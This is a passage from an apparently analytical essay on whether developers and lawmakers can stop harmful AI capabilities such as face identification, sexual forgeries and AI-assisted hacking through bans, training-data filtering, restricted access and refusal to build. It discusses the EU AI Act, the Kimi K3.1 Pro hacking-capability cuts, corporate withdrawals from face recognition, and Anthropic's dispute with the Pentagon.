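| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, at Georgetown University, reported a far lower figure in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (2022). They used software to find papers on six tasks, including face recognition, counting crowds and following one person from camera to camera. About 14,000 of the 260,000 English-language computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019, or 5.5%, mentioned one of these tasks. The share would have stayed below 7% even if they had included papers that used general terms such as "video surveillance".

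The gap comes mostly from the definitions. Kalluri and colleagues count as surveillance any gathering of data that someone could connect to other people. Under that definition, software that makes a driverless car brake for a pedestrian and a program that labels the furniture in a photograph of an office are both surveillance technology. The samples also differ, because the 100 papers all came from one conference and from the minority of work that patents cite. The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much vision research aims at watching people.

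The broad definition still has some merit, because a program that detects pedestrians does much of what a program for tracking demonstrators must do, whatever its developers intended. Kalluri and colleagues also searched the 200 documents for any that promised to keep data entirely under the control of the person it described, and found none.

Their computer count is weaker than their close reading. It classes a patent as surveillance if the text contains any word from a list that includes "prison" and "surveillance" but also "hand", "office" and "recommend". The researchers inspected ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable ones such as "store", but a patent containing the phrase "on the other hand" would apparently still qualify. By this count, the number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Much of that rise came from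 patents overall citing about three and a half times as many vision papers. The share of those papers cited by surveillance patents rose from 50% to 79%.

The Georgetown figure omits general-purpose research that surveillance also uses, which shows how hard it is to separate surveillance from the rest of computer vision. Acharya and colleagues left out face alignment, a step that face recognition depends on, because it also improves photo filters. They also left out methods for cleaning up grainy images, which help with both wedding photographs and security footage. About half of the vision papers from 2019 dealt with general-purpose tasks like these. That year's most cited paper on following people between cameras tracked shoppers through a supermarket, and its results suggested that general methods for training neural networks had helped more than any method designed for tracking people.

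If every researcher had refused to work on the six tasks, the field would have kept about 94% of its papers. But those papers would still have helped anyone willing to apply them to faces. A refusal broad enough to prevent that would have ended most of computer vision, including work on reading X-rays.

### Bans that depend on purpose and setting

Lawmakers can allow a capability and forbid some of its uses. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which lists the practices the Act bans outright, mostly works this way. The Act's text, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based.

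One ban prohibits police from using live facial recognition, or similar live identification of people at a distance, in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must permit each search, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand.

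Another ban covers software that infers people's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from their faces or bodies. It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired images and the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The first exception lets an auditor sort photographs by skin type to look for bias, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. The second makes it less clear what the police may do with the same kind of software.

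The text of both bans separates good uses from bad ones, and the first would rule out searching for peaceful critics. But to use an exception such as searching a station for a missing child within the hour, police must already have the cameras, software and trained staff, so the exceptions keep the whole capability in place. Reformers can accept this because they trust courts to enforce the limits, but people whose argument rests on institutions being weak cannot.

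A tool is easier to regulate by purpose when it has only one. Export controls that China proposed in October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware but only restrict exports of tools that find weaknesses in software, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Very few people outside laboratories need new malware, but every software company needs to find the weaknesses in its own software.

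### Sexual forgeries

The EU has gone further with software that makes sexual images of real people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). The first covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without the person's explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, regardless of consent. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) had supported the first ban because earlier rules mainly dealt with how such images spread on platforms, after the harm had begun.

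A company may not put a system on the market in either of these situations:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
2. The system's design, training or capabilities make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Some invented products show where the lines fall for adult images:

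| Product | May the company sell it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An app that undresses people in any photograph | No | Forgery is its purpose |
| A general image generator that undresses people on request and has no filters | No | The result is foreseeable and nothing prevents it |
| The same generator with up-to-date filters, which a few users evade | Yes, if the company responds to the evasion | The safeguards are adequate |
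| An app that makes nude pictures of users who have proved their consent | Yes | The person depicted has agreed |
| A generator that puts people in swimwear | Yes, under these rules | The picture shows no intimate parts |

The second condition is unusual because it applies to a general-purpose image generator whose makers did not intend it for forgery. The company can no longer defend itself by saying that the customer chose to make the forgery. This is a concession to people who say that developers are responsible for what they make possible.

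Even so, the regulation does not ban the capability. Its preamble lets companies develop models that are technically able to create or alter images, video and audio. A company may train a model that could forge a nude picture of anyone if it adds adequate safeguards before selling it. The preamble suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and pictures, and giving people a way to report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so the standard should rise as the tools improve.

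The lawmakers had a good reason to stop there. A model that can draw a realistic naked body for a medical student and change the clothes in a photograph already has both skills it needs to make a fake nude of a stranger. Engineers could weaken the first skill by removing all nudity from the training data, but doctors and artists would lose it too. The regulation explicitly allows medical simulations with the patient's consent, and it lets investigators and safety testers generate child abuse material where national law gives them that right.

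The rules are least likely to work on models whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, can be downloaded by anyone. A person who has the weights can switch off the filters or retrain the model. The regulation requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the company released the system, and it makes an exception for results that require significant technical modification. Courts will have to decide what "significant" means. A company will struggle to rely on the exception if disabling a filter means deleting one line of code, but it may well be safe if the change takes an expert a week, even though the expert can then share the altered model with everyone else.

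### Removing what a model learns from

Filters and refusals leave the capability in the model. Engineers can instead try to keep the model from learning it by removing the relevant material from the training data, in the hope that users then cannot trick the model into revealing that material.

Filtering training data has worked fairly well for separating harmful knowledge from useful knowledge in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons. They used a list of technical terms to flag documents, then a second program to select which of those to discard. The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions about biological threats and equally well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training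 the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that had received only the usual safety training after their initial training.

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reports that filtering pretraining data removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with little loss on other tasks.

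The filtered models in "Deep Ignorance" could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. The finding that filtering did not harm other abilities applies only to unrelated subjects. A vaccine researcher needs some of the same virology as a person making a weapon, and filtering out a document withholds it from both. The models also had fewer than 7 billion parameters, and a much larger model may be able to infer some of what the filter removed.

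Hacking ability has proved much harder to remove. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability had grown steadily during the later stages of training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training text and to security exercises among the tasks the model practised on. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

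To measure the effect, Moonshot gave models the source code of real software with recently disclosed flaws, such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint. A model succeeded if it could make the software run code of the attacker's choosing within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
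|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival with public weights | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over its predecessor. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. If we crudely assume that the score measures harm, r would be about 10%, as in the row for poor separation. An attacker can also try again after a failure, so the practical loss of capability may be smaller than the drop in score.

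Moonshot kept the model's useful capabilities largely intact. Its Kimi website reports a score of 65.7% for the released model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic programming work, just behind 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Without a matching score for the uncut version, this result doesn't show how much the cuts reduced performance.

The result was disappointing because most of hacking is programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program does with its memory, write a small program of its own, run it and fix what goes wrong. It needs all of these skills to repair ordinary bugs, so a model trained to program still learns most of what hacking requires, even if engineers remove texts about hacking from its training data.

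Moonshot did not claim to have removed the capability. It said that it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is an argument about marginal risk. Its own scores support the argument, because DeepSeek's public model already did better on the same test. Tests on simulated computer networks by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) were less reassuring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the released model as the first with public weights to match Claude Mythos 5, which was among the best closed models in June 2026. On that evidence, even after the cuts, K3.1 Pro gave attackers a level of cyber capability that they could not previously download.

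### Giving people different versions

Anthropic left the capability in and restricted who could use it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of one underlying model, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

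Checking who is asking can distinguish between people who send the same request, which a filter on requests can't do. Suppose that 1,000 people use the same words to ask a model to find a flaw in a server and prove that it is real. Of these, 950 own the server they ask about and 50 want to break into it. A filter that reads only the words must either help the 50 attackers or turn away the 950 owners. If the company's identity checks pass 90% of the owners and 4% of the attackers, it helps 855 owners and two attackers. It therefore refuses 96% of the attackers (r in the formula) and 10% of the owners (q).

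Restricted access can exclude small organisations, which often have the worst security but may lack the time or credentials to apply. The company also decides whom to trust, and it can make mistakes. Even with restrictions, thieves could steal the weights, or an approved customer could misuse the model.

Restricting a capability also works only until someone publishes a comparable model without restrictions. The weights of K3.1 Pro became public in November 2026, about five months after Mythos 5 appeared. In July, AISI had estimated that models with public weights trailed the best closed models by four to seven months at hacking. Defenders can repair a lot of software in five months, so the delay is useful, but a company that plans to restrict a capability permanently will probably fail.

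The most dangerous customers for surveillance tools have the best credentials. A vendor that sells face identification only to police keeps it from stalkers but supplies it to the one buyer that can jail protest leaders. The Chinese offices that used Claude to investigate religious groups were doing official work. A company could refuse particular governments or limit their uses by contract, but it would then have to judge which states are legitimate, which it can't determine by checking a customer's credentials.

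### Which capabilities separate

Engineers can remove a harmful capability with fairly little damage to useful ones if the harmful use requires something that most good uses don't. Biological weapons are the best example, because making one requires particular facts that appear in a small part of the scientific literature. Harmful uses that only apply ordinary skills to a different target are much harder to remove.

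| Capability | What the harmful use needs in addition | Removing it from the model | Restricting who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on biological weapons | Specialised facts | Works fairly well, at some cost to medical research | Works while the company keeps the weights |
| Undressing people in photographs | Almost nothing, since it combines two ordinary skills | Hard without losing legitimate nude images | Works with consent checks, but not for downloaded models |
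| Hacking | A target whose owner has not agreed | Works badly | Works for some months |
| Compiling dossiers on critics | A different person to read about | Hardly possible in a model that can summarise documents | Works badly against governments |
| Face identification | A different list of names | Impossible without losing the search for missing people | Works badly against governments |

A separate product is easier to remove than a capability inside a general-purpose model. Regulators can ban an app that makes fake nude images of real people without affecting medical software, and a developer can decline to build the app without making anyone else worse off. The same is true of a detector built to identify members of one ethnic minority. Refusing to build such products is therefore easiest to defend, although a general-purpose model may be able to do the same things.

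In face identification, by contrast, the harmful capability cannot be separated from the useful one. System B works the same way whether it is searching for 200 critics or a lost child. No training photograph teaches it to find dissidents, so engineers have nothing to remove. Any protection must therefore come from outside the matching software.

An engineer could build some of that protection into the surrounding system, for instance by making it accept only lists that a judge has signed electronically. This would stop a police officer from adding a former girlfriend, and would be worth doing in any country with independent courts. But in the invented demonstration, the government would get a judge to sign the list of 200 critics.

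## Whether refusing to build prevents the harm

A developer who can't remove the harmful part of a capability can still refuse to build any of it. But in the invented demonstration, a government that cannot buy System B from one company will try another. Many engineers conclude that refusing achieves nothing. Their reasoning, known as the replaceability argument, runs:

1. If this developer refuses, someone else will build the capability.
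2. The harm will then be the same.
3. Refusing costs the developer money, influence or a job.
4. Nobody has a good reason to make a sacrifice that protects no one.
5. So the developer has no good reason to refuse.

The claims about rivals, harm and cost are empirical, and they hold for some capabilities but not others. The claim about pointless sacrifices is moral, and people can reject it even if the argument has all its facts right.

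### Whether someone else will build it

Suppose that n other companies could build the capability, that each will do so with probability b, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them builds it is:

1 − (1 − b)^n

| Other companies able to build it | Each has a 50% chance of building | Each has a 20% chance of building |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 49% |
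| 20 | Almost 100% | 99% |

Refusing to build face identification is unlikely to prevent the harm, because companies in France, Japan, China and the United States already sell it, and anyone can download some of the systems. Refusing is more likely to work for the most capable language models, which only a few companies can train, at least until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model.

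Companies watch each other. A company that builds something only because it expects its rivals to build it makes them more likely to do so. A refusal can also spread. In June 2020 IBM said it was giving up face recognition, Amazon announced a pause two days later, and Microsoft made its own promise the day after that. If one company's refusal cuts each rival's chance of building from 50% to 20%, the chance that at least one of them builds falls sharply with three rivals but barely changes with twenty.

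But IBM may not have influenced the other two much. All three were responding to the protests that followed the police murder of George Floyd. Crockford and Takei of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) recall that campaigners had been asking Amazon since May 2018 to stop selling the technology to governments.

### Whether the harm will be the same

A replacement may arrive late, cost more or work badly. Let H be the harm that the capability does each year and T the number of years it stays in use. If the developer refuses, p is the chance that someone else builds it, d is the delay in years, and k is how harmful the replacement is compared with the original. Refusing then prevents this much harm:

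H × T − p × k × H × (T − d)

With an invented harm of 100 a year for ten years, the total at stake is 1,000.

| The replacement | p | k | d | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, immediate and identical | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain and identical, but a year late | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Likely, a year late and slightly less harmful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 271 |
| Certain, immediate and more harmful | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | −200 |

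The premise that the harm will be the same is true only in the top row. Engineers who say "someone else will build it" usually give a reason to think p is high, but that reason doesn't determine d or k.

A delay is worth more if somebody uses the time. Amazon said it hoped its pause would give Congress enough time to pass suitable rules. More than six years later, members of Congress were still proposing them. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes a bill that would require federal agencies to get explicit permission from Congress before using biometric systems.

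A higher price also limits what a government can do. If fewer sellers meant that System B cost the police $4 per demonstrator instead of $2, the same budget would cover half the crowd, and the police would find about 99 critics instead of 198. Engineers who refuse can also raise costs, because skilled people are scarce. AAC&U's *Why STEM Students Need to Learn Design Refusal* mentions that Axon, which makes the Taser, set up an AI ethics board after its executives realised they could not otherwise hire the best engineers.

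If the developer of System B refuses to build it and the police have to use the lower-quality System A, they find 78 fewer critics but wrongly flag about 97 more bystanders. The refusal protects some critics at the expense of bystanders, and the developer would have to defend that.

Brad Smith, then Microsoft's president, thought a replacement seller might be worse. While announcing that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to American police, he warned against letting all the responsible companies "cede this market to those who are not prepared to take a stance" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). The argument is good if the customer would accept a responsible seller's conditions, as a city police force might. It fails for System B, because a government that wants to find its critics won't sign a contract that forbids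 this, or won't comply with one.

### Taking part in a wrong

Suppose the secret police ask a locksmith to open a dissident's door, and a second locksmith will open it if the first refuses. The police will arrest the dissident either way, but most people would still say the first locksmith should refuse. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar point in 1973 with the example of George, an unemployed chemist who could take a job researching chemical weapons. If George declines, a keener chemist will get the job. Williams thought people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and that a simple comparison of outcomes leaves this out.

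Complicity means taking part in someone else's wrong. If complicity is itself a reason to refuse, the replaceability argument fails even when someone else would certainly build the same system. The argument also has an odd result when many people use it. If five companies could each build System B, each can truthfully say that another would have done so. By that reasoning, none of them had a reason to refuse, although together they gave the government its software.

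Critics reply that refusing protects the locksmith's conscience but does nothing for the dissident. They have a point, since refusing would be self-indulgent if the locksmith could take the job and use it to warn the dissident. But very few engineers intend to sabotage the product when they argue that someone else would build it anyway.

The idea of complicity is easy to apply to someone who knows about a wrong and contributes directly to it, such as an engineer who writes software that identifies members of a minority for a police force that persecutes them. It is much less useful to an engineer who writes face identification software for a charity that looks for missing children. That engineer isn't taking part in any wrong yet, and has to decide by predicting what later users will do.

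### The 2020 withdrawals

IBM's promise attracted the most praise. In a letter to Congress, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed the use of any technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling and said IBM would no longer offer "general purpose" face recognition. AI Business asked IBM what "general purpose" meant and whether it would still do custom work for governments, but got no answer.

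Wilding reports in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that IBM signed a £54.7 million contract in 2023 to build a biometrics platform for the British Home Office. The platform starts with fingerprints and later adds face matching, first for immigration officials and then for the police. It compares one photograph with many stored ones, which IBM had described in September 2020 as the kind of face recognition most likely to lead to human rights violations. IBM replied that the platform could not take in video and so could not pick faces out of a crowd. That distinguishes it from System B, but police who already had a photograph of a demonstrator would not need video to search for a match.

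Amazon's pause on police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service, was narrow. The company extended the pause indefinitely in 2021. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that, about two weeks after the announcement, Amazon's terms of service confined the ban to comparing faces in criminal investigations and exempted searches for missing people. In January 2024, a government inventory showed that the FBI was using Rekognition to look for things such as nudity, weapons and "other identifying information". Amazon said this didn't break its promise, and the FBI would not say whether it could use the face recognition features.

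Whether Amazon kept even the narrower promise is also disputed. A former employee, Charles Forrest, claimed in a British lawsuit that the company had sold Rekognition to police in the UK and indirectly sold face recognition to Russia, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. Amazon says it has not let police use face comparison.

Amazon never stopped developing facial recognition. In July 2026, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* still advertised real-time searches of video against tens of millions of faces. The company had only refused to serve one kind of customer for one purpose. Reformers recommend this kind of restriction, but a ban on the capability would require much more.

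Microsoft's promise has lasted best. In 2020 it said it would not sell face recognition to American police until a national law based on human rights was in place. By 2023 its terms prohibited use of the technology by or for state and local police in the United States. Microsoft says it also began requiring new customers to apply for access to its face recognition tools and removed software that guessed sensitive attributes. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition* reports that in May 2024 the company extended the ban on American police to a service that gives customers access to OpenAI's models. Police in other countries can still buy much of the technology that Microsoft withholds from American police.

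These refusals mostly cost the companies little money, contrary to the premise that refusal is costly. IBM's face recognition business was already so small that leaving it was unlikely to affect profits, according to an Associated Press report quoted in The Hustle's *Big Tech is social distancing from facial recognition, sort of*. Microsoft had no American police customers for the technology when it promised not to sell to them. Amazon had more to lose, since it had sold Rekognition to police in Oregon and Florida and marketed it hard to others, as Privacy SOS complained in 2018. But when a company gives up few sales, its refusal also takes little technology away from the police.

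American police went on using face recognition from other suppliers after IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling it to them, and Porcha Woodruff's wrongful arrest came in 2023. *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data* (Kimery, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a company called Vidizmo was offering software that adds face recognition to footage exported from Flock's licence plate cameras. Nobody has measured how much more the police would have bought if the three companies had kept selling, so the withdrawals may have reduced police use, though they did not end it.

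### Project Maven

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's involvement in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract. It also published principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, and Palantir became the programme's best-known contractor. In February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles. For several years the employees had changed what their own company did, which matters if complicity matters, but they did not stop the programme. Their success also depended on managers who feared losing them. A company under pressure from a powerful customer may find it harder to refuse, as Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon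 suggests.

### Why organisations give up on systems

Famous protests are a poor guide to why organisations usually give up on AI systems. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) studies cases, taken from two places, in which organisations decided not to build a proposed system (non-development) or to stop building or using one (abandonment).

One source was a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. Of its 2,109 entries, 143 described the organisation's response with a word such as "suspension" or "withdrawal". The researchers read these and kept the 91 in which someone had actually given up an AI system. In 85% of those cases, the system was already in use.

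The other was an anonymous survey of 28 people who work on AI systems. They described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought their organisations should have abandoned but didn't.

| Reason that played a part | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Technical problems, such as poor data or performance | About 25 | 14 |
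| Too little money, time or expertise | 4 | 9 |
| Legal concerns | Nearly 40 | 1 |

(Many cases had several reasons.)

The samples differ because they collect cases in different ways. A system enters the database when a journalist or campaigner notices it, usually after launch and because it has hurt someone. The survey reached people who could see the budget, which outsiders can't, and who also remembered dull projects that no journalist would report, such as a tool for summarising software engineers' notifications.

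This effect can be strong. Suppose companies abandon 1,000 systems, 900 before launch for technical or financial reasons and 100 after launch for ethical reasons. If the public hears about 1% of the early cases and 80% of the later ones, a database of publicly known cases will contain 9 early cases and 80 later ones. Ethical concerns would then account for about 90% of the recorded cases but only 10% of all cases.

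The survey is far too small to establish the true percentage, and people chose whether to answer it. The 91 cases also do not mean that organisations abandon 4% of harmful systems, because many withdrawals are never recorded in the database. The reasons organisations give can also mislead. When Stanford took down Alpaca, a language model that critics said produced misinformation, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it. IBM gave a moral reason for leaving a business that earned it little.

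Still, the finding matters for the replaceability argument, because rivals may share some reasons for stopping but not others. If a company drops a project because nobody can measure the thing it is meant to predict, its rivals will face the same problem. If it stops for lack of money, a richer rival can take over. If it stops for moral reasons, a rival that doesn't share them has one fewer competitor.

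Chappidi and Singh also found that abandoned systems often come back. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. Malta halted a video surveillance programme and appointed a new board for it years later. Several people in the survey expected their employers to try again when they had more time or staff. In three cases the organisation found it cheaper or easier to have someone else do the work, so it may still have used the capability without building it.

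### How campaigns end a system

Campaigners can make an organisation stop when it would rather continue. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms and found six stages:

1. Discovery: the public learns that the system exists or does harm. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before residents knew.
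2. Diagnosis: critics collect evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups, researchers and nurses estimated how a proposed algorithm would affect the home care of 1,200 patients.
3. Dissemination: critics spread the news. Oregon decided to drop a tool for predicting child maltreatment two weeks after the Associated Press wrote about it.
4. Dialogue: the owner answers, often with a denial. An executive at an American eating disorders charity accused a woman of lying about harmful advice from its chatbot, then took it back.
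5. Decision: the owner repairs the system, abandons it or does nothing, unless a court or legislature decides first.
6. Death: the owner switches the system off and deals with the damage. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family it had falsely accused of benefits fraud.

Campaigns can repeat the stages, reorder them or skip a few. The owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems in at least one place. Johnson and colleagues picked cases with plenty of public information, and a campaign that nobody noticed would have left little, so these figures don't give a success rate for campaigns.

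Campaigns against consumer products succeeded faster than campaigns against systems that organisations use on other people. Chatbot users know the chatbot exists and can post its worst answers online, but people in a crowd may not know that software is checking their faces. Systems that other work depended on were also harder to remove. Lawsuits could force an unwilling owner to stop, but they took years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut some people's home care, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts before they won a settlement.

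These findings are discouraging for the people at the hypothetical demonstration. The government has no reason to tell them about System B, and anyone who publicises it is probably already on the list. A campaign would therefore have to target the seller, preferably in a country with a free press.

Even a successful campaign against a product may only move it to other customers or owners. After several American cities dropped PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen, the company behind it still had contracts with dozens of others. A month after Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company renamed itself Geolitica. In 2023 another police supplier, SoundThinking, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property and continued to maintain versions of the software.

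Refusing to build a tool before any of it exists leaves no software for anyone to rename and resell. AAC&U describes engineering students at Olin College in Massachusetts who had agreed to build a tool to help a charity find victims of human trafficking by collecting online data. They realised that it could also expose voluntary sex workers, and that they would have no say in whom the charity targeted or whether it passed data to the police. They declined to build it, though the charity could have asked somebody else.

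### Rules that bind everyone

If one company refuses to build a capability, its rivals can build it instead, so a rule that covers the rivals too should work better. The most encouraging example is the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, part of a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. It forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently. More than 100 states have joined, and there is no sign that any army has used such weapons on a large scale.

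The protocol had several advantages. States agreed to it before armies had come to depend on the weapons. It covers one purpose, permanent blinding, so armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide missiles, even if these accidentally blind someone. Each state gave up a weapon it could do without and got the same promise from others. But the protocol does not forbid anyone to develop or make blinding lasers. Johnson and colleagues found that all the laws relevant to their cases likewise targeted the use of a technology, not its development.

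In 2020 the American Institute of Architects banned its members from designing spaces for executions or prolonged solitary confinement, as Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) recounts. The architect Raphael Sperry had started campaigning for the ban 17 years earlier. Opponents raised the same worry as Brad Smith, that less humane designers would do the work instead. Sperry's side won partly because it is hard to imagine a humane version of either kind of space.

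Under the rule, members can turn down a commission to design an execution chamber without worrying that another member will take the job. But architects can practise without belonging to the institute, and a state can convert an existing room without any architect. The rule is good evidence that a profession can agree on what its members should not do, but much weaker evidence that fewer people are executed or spend years alone in a cell as a result.

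Blinding lasers and execution chambers are easy to recognise, and hardly anyone needs them for a good purpose. A detector made to pick out one ethnic minority is similar, so a treaty or professional rule against it could work in much the same way. No professional body includes most engineers, but engineers could still refuse to build the detector, and governments could forbid their companies to export it.

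Face identification has almost none of these advantages. Many companies sell it, police already depend on it, and inspecting the software can't show whether it will next be used to find lost children or critics. A single developer who refuses to build System B will therefore probably delay the government by a few months or make it pay a little more. To have more effect, the developer would need the other leading sellers to refuse too, or their home governments to stop them from selling to this government.

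## Who should decide

A government that bans exports of System B decides for every company in the country, and people may fairly ask what gives it the authority to do so. They may ask the same about a judge who approves a search, a company that turns down a customer or an engineer who refuses to write the code. Any of them could be right about face identification without having the authority to decide on it.

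### Why good judgement is not authority

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the example of a friend who spends impulsively and picks risky investments. You might invest much better and care about your friend, but that wouldn't entitle you to run your friend's finances. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they separate three questions about power:

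- Who may hold it?
- How must they exercise it?
- What may they use it for?

Expertise mostly helps people use power well, and accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how they use it. Stone and Mittelstadt understand legitimacy as a question of who may hold power, so they criticise both the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan and "Against Predictive Optimization" for discussing it largely in terms of accuracy and goals. Even if the bail tool COMPAS never made a mistake, it would still be an open question why its maker, Northpointe, should influence who waits for trial in jail.

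Public acceptance doesn't settle whether a capability should be built either. People thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until they learned what the companies were doing. Stone and Mittelstadt think the public is especially likely to misjudge automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, assume computers are objective, and can't inspect proprietary software. Even if a poll had shown that Muscovites liked paying metro fares by facial recognition, the police would not have been entitled to use the same cameras to search for protesters.

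The three questions can have different answers. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that apartheid South Africa was right to enforce its laws against murder, although the regime was illegitimate. It follows that a legitimate government can also use its power for a wicked purpose, so knowing who is entitled to decide doesn't settle the argument about System B.

### Consent, public reason and democracy

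Political philosophers have mainly asked what entitles a state to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt apply three of the philosophers' theories to automated decisions and find problems with each.

The first is consent. If people agree to a power over them, it no longer conflicts with their freedom. But they must know what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative. A pedestrian who hasn't noticed a camera can't agree to it, and a defendant can't choose a court that doesn't use risk scores. Poor people usually have the fewest alternatives, so they are the most likely to face systems they haven't validly consented to. Consent works best when little is at stake, as with an app that reads its user's character from a selfie.

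Public reason, a theory developed by John Rawls, requires a society's basic rules to be ones that no reasonable person would reject. This easily rules out a search for peaceful critics, because free speech is among those rules. It helps much less with a search for violent suspects, because someone has to decide how many innocent people the police may stop to find one more suspect, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

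Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation. On this theory, power is objectionable because it lets some people decide for others, and democracy corrects this by giving everyone equal influence. Voters needn't set the matching threshold themselves. Legislators already authorise insurance companies and set conditions for them without calculating anyone's premium, and they could do the same for automated systems. Rich people have more influence than poor people in every real democracy, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

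Equal influence can still produce a terrible decision. Suppose that all 10,000 people at the hypothetical demonstration vote on whether the police should use System B. The 200 critics would have only 2% of the votes, even though they would suffer nearly all the harm. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that democracy guarantees no particular outcome, but their version of democracy also requires free elections, informed voters and ways to contest what representatives do. A government that hunts its critics destroys these conditions, so even a majority can't authorise System B without undermining the source of its own authority. The theory gives less protection to groups that the majority merely dislikes, such as welfare claimants.

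### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, fought in public over who should decide how the military could use AI. The US District Court for the Northern District of California gives the background in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

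That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

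Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for the two limits. (The administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and said the law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected to them for now on the grounds that today's models are too unreliable to control them and proper oversight doesn't yet exist.

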